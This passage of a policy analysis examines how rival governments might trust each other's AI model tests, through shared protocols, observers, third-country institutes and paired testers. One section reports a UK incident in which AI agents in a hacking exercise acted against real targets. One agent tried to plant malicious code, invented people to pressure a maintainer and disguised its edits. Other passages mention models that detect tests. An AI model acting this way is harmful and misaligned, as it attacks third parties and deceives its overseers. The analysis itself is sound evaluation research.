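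## Would shared protocols and observers make results believable?

Two institutes can usefully discuss a difference between their scores only if they ran the same test. The American and Soviet teams of 1988 measured the same explosions. AI institutes would need a shared protocol, a written test plan that both sides accept before either sees a result. They might also need observers to confirm that everyone followed it. Allied institutes have tried joint testing three times, and their results differed even though nobody had a reason to cheat.

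### Three rounds of testing among friends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links state evaluators from the United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan and other friendly governments, but not from China.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Their experts met every week. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Yet the American team measured 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams found the cause only after they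 had exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

If a Chinese institute had scored an American model 6.5 points too low, many people in Washington would have suspected bias. Without the code and logs, the institute could not have shown that it had made an honest mistake.

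The three teams' scores differed more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and America's 82.7, and none of them was an error. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining their instructions, while the others used basic ones. The British and American teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, which don't cover the choice of prompt. Someone who read only the British result would have had no reason to suspect that the model could score nine points higher.

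Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next round, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Nine members took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia also ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin.

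An AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader had passed the answer because of the warning. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, also found that a question about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada. The United States and China disagree about far more than copyright terms, so a test they shared may have more questions that don't work in both countries.

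*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same nine members then tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaked personal data. Two AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Both graders tended to be more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. An AI grader could therefore unintentionally favour a model tested in English over one tested in Chinese.

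Britain led the hacking tests and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office, using two open models. The teams began with identical settings and then changed one at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing individual tools made no significant difference. Raising the randomness of the answers hurt one model but not the other. One model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit to 5 million barely helped it.

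That is encouraging for rivals, because it suggests that some differences in set-up are harmless once both sides agree on the tasks. But the teams tested only two models, and neither did well on the harder benchmark. A stronger model might have made better use of the extra tokens.

The United States is not among the listed participants in the two later rounds, although the hacking teams used code that CAISI had written. No Chinese institute took part in any round, even when the tests were in Mandarin. The exercises are good evidence of how much honest teams' results differ, but those teams were willing to share their logs with each other, and rivals may not be.

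### What the protocol has to fix

Each part of a protocol would prevent a problem that the allied teams either met or warned about.

| Part of the protocol | What both sides settle beforehand | What happened in the joint exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact file, its numerical precision and the machines that run it | The 2024 teams warned that each of these can change a score |
| Questions | The set, its translations and which answers count as harmful | A copyright question lost its point in Canada |
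| Elicitation | Prompts, worked examples, tools and token limit | Reading scores differed by nine points |
| Scoring | The answer-reading software, the AI grader's instructions and the human checks | AI graders disagreed with people on up to 41% of tasks |
| Runs | The number of attempts and how to combine them | One model had mixed results on 45 of 79 hacking tasks |
| Reporting | A date for publishing every run, including failures and abandoned ones | The teams discussed rules for negative results only after the 2024 scores had diverged |

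The number of attempts needed depends on the claim. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the average success rate stopped falling after about five attempts per task. Testing a claim that a model never breaks into a network takes many more. If the model succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, it has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95 to the tenth power). Evaluators would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

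A shared protocol can also lead every evaluator to the same wrong result. If the three institutes had all used the British prompt for the reading test, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 73 and underrated the model. Rivals would therefore need two kinds of run. In a fixed run, both sides would use identical settings so that they could compare their scores. In an open run, which is the better guide to a dangerous ability, each side would try its own best methods and publish its highest score.

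The publication date has to bind both sides even if one withdraws. Otherwise, a government that dislikes the early results can leave the exercise and keep them secret.

### From watching a screen to working in the laboratory

A protocol sets out what the testers should do, and observers can check whether they did it. Closer observation catches more departures from the protocol but also reveals more sensitive information, and both countries' export and secrecy laws could prevent a visit.

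| Form of observation | What it would catch | What it could miss | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed run | Skipped tasks and discarded attempts | A substituted model, or earlier runs | Whatever appears on the screen |
| Exchanged logs | Scoring errors, weak prompts and runs cut short | Invented or missing logs | Full transcripts, including successful attacks |
| Visiting staff | Half-hearted elicitation | Work done when the visitors are out | Testing methods, on both sides |
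| Supervised test room | Changed files and unrecorded runs | A later change to the model before release | Questions and answers, if visitors can carry notes out |
| Embedded evaluator | Late changes, buried results and problems during training | Projects the company hides | Unreleased abilities, training methods and security arrangements |

Exchanging logs probably gives the most information for the least access. The logs were enough to explain Singapore's low mathematics score without anyone travelling. A dishonest institute could invent logs, but if the model were open-weight, the other side could check them by rerunning a random selection.

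An observer in the room can't tell from a screen which model is answering. A code computed from the model's file would identify it, but any adjustment before release changes the code. Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, therefore suggest a tamper-proof record of every change, which could show that the released model is the tested one with only small alterations. Once the model is on sale, evaluators could repeat some tests through the public service to see whether it performs similarly.

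Scher and Thiergart think these methods could eventually work with a participating but dishonest developer. They warn that secure tests could be several years away if existing chips have unrepairable flaws. Until then, inspectors could watch the tests alongside the developer's staff. Scher and Thiergart consider this better than self-reported results, which they say give very little confidence alone. But they see a conflict between giving inspectors enough access and protecting secrets.

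A supervised test room is meant to reduce that conflict. Both sides could inspect the computers, load the model together, disconnect the network, guard the door and destroy the disks afterwards. Scher and Thiergart describe a larger version, a data centre that both governments trust not to leak. They favour it for tests in which evaluators retrain the model or study its internal workings, because these are hard to plan fully in advance. But they warn that even there, it may be hard to confirm that the developer has brought the right model.

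Embedded evaluators would have the deepest access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as the first of three steps to slow AI progress. He committed Anthropic to that step whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Little is publicly known about how far either company has kept its promise.

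An evaluator who is present during training could notice that a company had trained its model on a test, or had tested one version and released another. Officials in Beijing would still want to know who paid the evaluator and whether the company could block a report. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and an embedded evaluator who accepted a similar condition would reassure a rival much less than one who could publish freely. Beijing would not have these concerns about a Chinese state employee embedded at Anthropic, but that employee would see almost everything that the American government wants to keep from China.

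### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain spent a decade inspecting the products of a Chinese company that it did not fully trust. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff read the source code of equipment that Huawei sold to British phone networks and looked for weaknesses. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, but the government security-vetted them.

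In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government set up an oversight board the following year. Its chair was a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, and his deputy was a Huawei executive. Other members came from government and the phone companies. Outside auditors checked each year whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

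The board's early reports concluded that the centre had dealt adequately with the risks. From 2018, it would give only "limited assurance", though the centre had not caught Beijing planting a backdoor. British officials blamed poor engineering for the defects in Huawei's products, and said in the 2019 report that they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which made it hard to know whether Huawei had fixed a flaw everywhere.

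Engineers write source code, and other software converts it into the program that a machine runs. Huawei's process for doing this was so inconsistent that the centre also couldn't generally show that the code it had read matched the programs in British networks. Even with vetted staff, full access to the code and years to work, the centre could not reliably establish the first of the six links between a test and a decision.

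In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered phone companies to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. New American sanctions prompted the decision because they would force Huawei to find other chips, and British experts did not think they could vouch for equipment built with those chips.

The centre's harsh reports suggest that a tester can be credible even when the company under test pays for it, provided that someone else controls what is published. Huawei wanted to sell to British networks, so it accepted this arrangement, even though an agency with its own hackers would learn about flaws in its products. Beijing has no similar leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic because they don't offer their models in mainland China. Washington doesn't need a centre to inspect Chinese models that it can download.

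An AI version of the centre could identify the product more easily, from its file code, but inspecting it would be harder. Engineers could read Huawei's source code, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers, and inspectors can't find a hidden behaviour by reading them.

### Which tests could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues assess possible areas of cooperation for four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a partner do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. They consider protocols easier to share than evaluations because protocols mostly record what both sides already know, while a joint test may give the visitor access to the model and the host's testing systems.

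They also see large differences in risk between evaluations. Writing a benchmark together or testing whether a model gives false or biased answers carries little risk. Sharing elicitation methods is riskier, because a method that draws out a model's best performance in a test can also improve a product.

Tests for false and biased content may not expose secrets, but the two governments' political standards conflict. Reliability looks like a better place to start. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and considerable common ground on reliability. They collected the documents in April 2024, before the Trump administration changed American policy, so the agreement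 may have weakened since. Even so, testing whether a model invents medical facts would reveal little sensitive information and should offend neither government.

At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a more ambitious proposal for technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they detect a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also asked how to build sandboxes (sealed test environments) that actually contain the models. Both countries have models that detect tests, so both would gain from better methods. However, details of a sandbox's weaknesses would also help someone trying to defeat it.

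The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that biological, nuclear and similar risks may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread, but Bucknall and colleagues class weapons tests as sensitive. Both positions can hold if the governments discuss which AI abilities would be alarming without sharing their test questions. A joint test would be much harder to arrange. American nuclear laboratories have been assessing Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and no Chinese observer could attend.

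### Who would sign and run it?

Even a harmless protocol needs an institution on each side that understands the tests and can commit its government. The Asia Society argues that neither country has one, and calls this the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows how to test models but can't regulate them or decide on their release. The Treasury leads the talks, but it doesn't usually handle AI and Bessent's staff is small. In China, the foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate but can't direct the security, industrial and planning bodies whose cooperation a test would need.

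The two sides' technical bodies also work differently, since CnAISDA leaves testing to its members. The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a smaller group of them with more authority. One candidate, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its participation awkward. American officials, including CAISI's, have also had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers.

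American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the administration in Washington changed. The Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of participants, who were diplomats and security officials without technical staff or authority over frontier models. Hostility between the governments and the new president's priorities could also explain much of it. Still, such turnover would disrupt a testing programme more than an annual meeting, because the same experts would need to return every few months. The Asia Society expects the present process to take at least one to two years.

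### The case against testing together

Some objections concern leaks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a precise test for a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to build a model that has it. Visitors can also learn elicitation methods, and the more capable side has more to lose. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

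A calibration exercise with open-weight models and harmless tasks would avoid most leaks, but the institutes would learn little from it about the closed models that worry both governments most. The exercises that are easiest to approve are therefore the least useful for deciding whether to rely on a rival's clearance of a new model.

Joint testing could also give a weak result more authority than it deserves. Reporters and customers might take a score with both governments' names on it as official approval, even if the test had covered only invented facts. Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies have often used international standard-setting to advance their own interests, so the protocol could favour one side's industry. The economic officials who lead the current dialogue may not want a bad test result to spoil a trade negotiation.

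The Huawei board ran the same risk, since Huawei could point to its own inspection centre as proof of good faith. The board protected its reputation by announcing that it could no longer give full assurance. It could do that because British officials led it and didn't need Huawei's consent to criticise the company. A committee of American and Chinese officials that acts only by agreement could not issue a similar warning unless both governments approved. The protocol should therefore let each institute publish its own scores and a list of what it could not check, without requiring them to agree on whether the model is safe.

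## Could a third country do the testing?

An institute in a third country could criticise a model without either rival's consent, but being foreign to both doesn't make it neutral. Both governments would have to accept it before they knew its results, and neither could be allowed to control its funding. It would need equal access to American and Chinese models, staff skilled enough to draw out a model's best performance, and the freedom to publish what it found.

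Equal access is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed. An honest tester that ran every test it could would therefore publish more about flaws in Chinese models than in American ones. It might also report a flaw in an American model privately before release, giving the developer time to fix it, while the Chinese developer first learned of its model's flaw from the published results.

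### Britain's institute and its August report

UK AISI has the strongest technical record of any candidate. It has tested American models before release and Chinese open-weight models after release, and its estimate of how far the Chinese models trail American ones was close to CAISI's. According to ASPI, UK AISI also found that DeepSeek's safeguards against hacking requests could fail if a user asked again.

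On 4 August 2026, UK AISI published bad news about two American companies. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of an exercise in which AI agents had to hack into simulated networks. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
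|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The table doesn't give a reliable rate for either model, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

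The report is good evidence of independence. The institute named the models a week after discovering the incident, although it depends on their developers for access. It also admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The institute planned an outside review by METR.

But silence would also have been risky, because the agent had acted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and a stranger had already caught it. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently reported their own incidents, so the British report added to their existing embarrassment.

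In Beijing, Dong opened the August essay on proof and promises with the 19 actions, as evidence that capable systems are hard to control, then argued for repeatable third-party tests. Dong did not mention the faults in the British set-up. But a Chinese scholar loses nothing by citing a finding against American models. The Chinese government would show much more trust in the institute by accepting the finding about DeepSeek's safeguards, but no Chinese official is known to have done so.

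The American company Anthropic has credited the institute with finding vulnerabilities in its models, but Anthropic is not a government, and it wanted to fix the vulnerabilities. Neither government is publicly known to have accepted a third country's adverse result on a model from its own country as grounds for action.

### How Britain lost its access for a while

Four weeks after the report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out. Later in September, the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said the reason was that "they're American companies".

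There is little evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute, though the timing invites that suspicion. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The August report had also embarrassed OpenAI, though less, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, blamed the White House's order for Anthropic's decision. However, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted an earlier report that Anthropic hadn't explained the decision.

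The Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. By December the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that helps draw up one set of global standards, and plans to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency. An official in Beijing would find the offer hard to accept, because Britain had to lobby Washington to recover its access to new models and its institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

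Britain's freedom to publish also has limits. In January, Narayan refused to tell Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, because the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many tests ended without a report.

### Singapore's institute and its private testers

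Singapore is an easier choice politically. Its safety institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that works with IMDA, the government's media and technology agency. IMDA and Singapore's National Research Foundation fund the centre with a S$50 million grant, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, so neither rival pays for it.

The institute specialises in testing models in many languages and checking whether AI agents leak private data. It led much of the allied joint testing, in which no Chinese institute took part. But the partners in its 2026 regional red-teaming challenge included Beijing-based Concordia AI, along with bodies from Brunei, Cambodia, India and Indonesia, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). Concordia isn't a state evaluator, so its participation is only a modest sign that the Chinese government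 might cooperate.

GovTech, another Singaporean agency, publishes *Responsible AI Bench*, which compares 68 models on refusals, factual reliability and fairness in local settings. The tests are useful to a government choosing a chatbot, but they don't measure whether a model can attack a power grid.

Singapore has depended on other people's tests of the models that worry governments most. In May 2026 its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the government had no access to Anthropic's Mythos and so "cannot test the model ourselves". It was relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the laboratories. After the US government's June order against foreign access to Anthropic's models, MDDI (2026) said that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, and planned to spread its risk across several providers.

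Singapore is trying to improve its position by working with American companies. Its agencies and Microsoft agreed to explore how governments could get access to frontier models for safety tests, TechNode Global reported. The digital ministry has also expanded a partnership with Google and signed an agreement with OpenAI, according to EDB's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment*. Such deals may be the only way for a small country to get access, but they would give Beijing a reason to question a favourable result for any of the three companies.

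Private Singaporean testers are more independent of ministers. Neo Research measured how often Chinese and American models recognise a test, and published results favourable to neither country. However, it used scenarios originally developed by Anthropic, as Chow noted, so a Chinese critic could still object to the questions. A private tester also needs customers, most obviously developers, and has no official power to demand anything from them.

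### Brussels, Shanghai and the United Nations

The EU's AI Office is the only candidate with a legal right to test. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Those powers took effect in August 2026. They cover both American and Chinese models, but not models that developers haven't yet offered in Europe.

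ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had to wait for access. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Irish Times observed that the Trump administration had rejected the EU's AI rules and Beijing had ignored them. Neither government is therefore likely to see a verdict from the EU's AI Office as neutral, although their companies may have to comply with it.

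China has founded an international body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), under an agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system. Eight more countries soon joined. The 37 members include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Singapore or any EU country.

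WAICO plans to train people in developing countries, match suppliers of AI with users, and support the UN's work on AI. None of this involves testing models, and its leadership was still unsettled in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards. WAICO's governing council can set up working groups and admit observers, so it could add testing later. Kenya would be a useful member of a testing group, since it also took part in two rounds of the allied joint tests. But China proposed WAICO, hosts it and belongs to it, so the US would have even more reason to doubt its results on a Chinese model than China has to doubt British results on an American one.

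The United Nations has the broadest membership but the least capacity to test. Its scientific panel on AI, set up in 2025, reviews existing research and doesn't evaluate models. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The two rivals together pay about two-fifths of the UN's regular budget, so either could put pressure on a UN testing body by paying late.

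| Candidate | Acceptable to both? | Funding neither rival controls? | Skill | Access | Free to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Doubtful in Beijing | Yes | Strongest | American models early if Washington agrees, Chinese ones after release | Largely, but it doesn't list every test |
| Singapore's institute | Possibly | Yes | Good on languages and data leaks | Weak for restricted American models | Untested on a major adverse result |
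| Neo Research | Possibly | Depends on its clients | Narrower | Models open to the public | Depends on its contracts |
| EU AI Office | Neither accepts its rules | Yes | Growing | Legal right once a model is on the EU market | Limited by trade secrets |
| WAICO | No, for Washington | Doubtful, since China hosts it | No known testing | None known | Untested |
| UN bodies | Doubtful in Washington | Partly | No testers of their own | None | Member states may object |

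No candidate meets every condition. Britain has the skill and the early access, but it is an American ally. Singapore comes closest to being acceptable to both sides, and its lack of skill would be easier to address than Britain's alliance because it could buy or borrow some of the skill it needs.

### What would still get in the way

Even if both governments approved, a tester of closed models would depend on permission that could be withdrawn. University of Surrey researchers advise countries to negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Washington could still have issued its June order under such a guarantee, but doing so would have broken a promise to an ally and harmed relations. A small state has little to threaten in return. The strongest protection might be a rule that both rivals lose the tester's services if either cuts off access.

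Staffing is also difficult. Beijing would trust an institute more if it employed Chinese testers alongside Americans and others. But when Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it checked users' nationality, according to SC Magazine UK, so only some members of a mixed team might be able to open the model. The laboratories can also hire away the best testers at salaries no public institute can match. Testers who expect to apply to a laboratory have a reason to avoid offending it, and most of the likely employers are American. Requiring testers to wait before joining a company they had tested would help, though it would make recruiting harder.

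Testers who rent computers also depend on the companies that own them. Foreign cloud companies own and run most of the AI computing in the UK, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. A cloud company subject to US law might have to cut off a tester or hand over the tester's data. An institute that owned its computers would avoid that risk when testing open-weight models, but the best chips would still come from American designers and be subject to US export controls.

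A successful neutral institute would also attract spies from both sides, because it would know the weaknesses of unreleased American and Chinese models. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, said in October that the AI companies' security could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A small institute with less money would probably be easier to steal from.

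A third country would find it nearly impossible to test whether a model's answers would really help someone build a nuclear bomb, because the tester has to know how to build one and the states that know keep it secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other countries acquire such weapons. Singapore, for example, couldn't write or grade the most sensitive questions. Britain could, but it shares nuclear secrets with the United States under a 1958 agreement, so its involvement would do little to reassure Beijing. Third countries could contribute more to tests on hacking, and on biology where the relevant science is public.

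### One tester from each side, and a third to settle disputes

Each government could name a tester it trusts, so the two would not have to choose a single neutral institute. Both testers would examine the same model, and a third would settle any disagreements. Commercial arbitration often works this way, with each party choosing one arbitrator and a third person chairing the panel.

The invented testers from the discussion of incentives show how much would depend on the third one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 American models are dangerous. Washington chooses the protective tester, which passes most dangerous models, and Beijing chooses the hostile one, which condemns most safe ones. If their error rates are the same as before and their errors are independent, their verdicts divide as follows:

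| Verdicts | Models out of 1,000 | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "safe" | 160 | 2% |
| Both say "dangerous" | 52 | 75% |
| They disagree | 788 | 20% |

When the two testers agree, the result is informative because at least one of them has ruled against its own bias. But they agree on only about one model in five. When they disagree, the reader's estimate stays at 20%, because the two biases in this example are equal and opposite. The third tester would decide almost four cases in five, so the governments would again have to look for a neutral institute.

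Pairing still has two advantages. Two testers as accurate as the strict one in the earlier example would disagree on only about 11% of the models. Much more frequent disagreement would show that at least one tester was biased or careless, though not which one. The third tester's job could also be much smaller than judging whether a model is safe. If one tester reports a break-in and the other doesn't, the third can read the transcript and rerun that task. Singapore's institute could do this for an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and for many disputes it would need less skill than the original testers.

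The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already works with laboratories from rival states. It sends samples to at least two laboratories from an approved list that includes American and Chinese ones. Laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to stay on the list. The organisation also mixes in control samples whose contents it knows. A similar scheme for AI could give each tester several unlabelled models, including an open one whose abilities are well established. If a tester marked that model too harshly or too gently, the error would be visible. It would be harder to hide which country a model came from, since its style may reveal who made it or its answers may name the developer.

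Washington and Beijing would have to choose the third tester before any dispute arose, because afterwards each would prefer whoever seemed likely to agree with it. They could approve a short list of institutes and draw one by lot for each case. Drawing lots would also make it harder to pressure a small state, since neither government would know in advance which country would do the testing.
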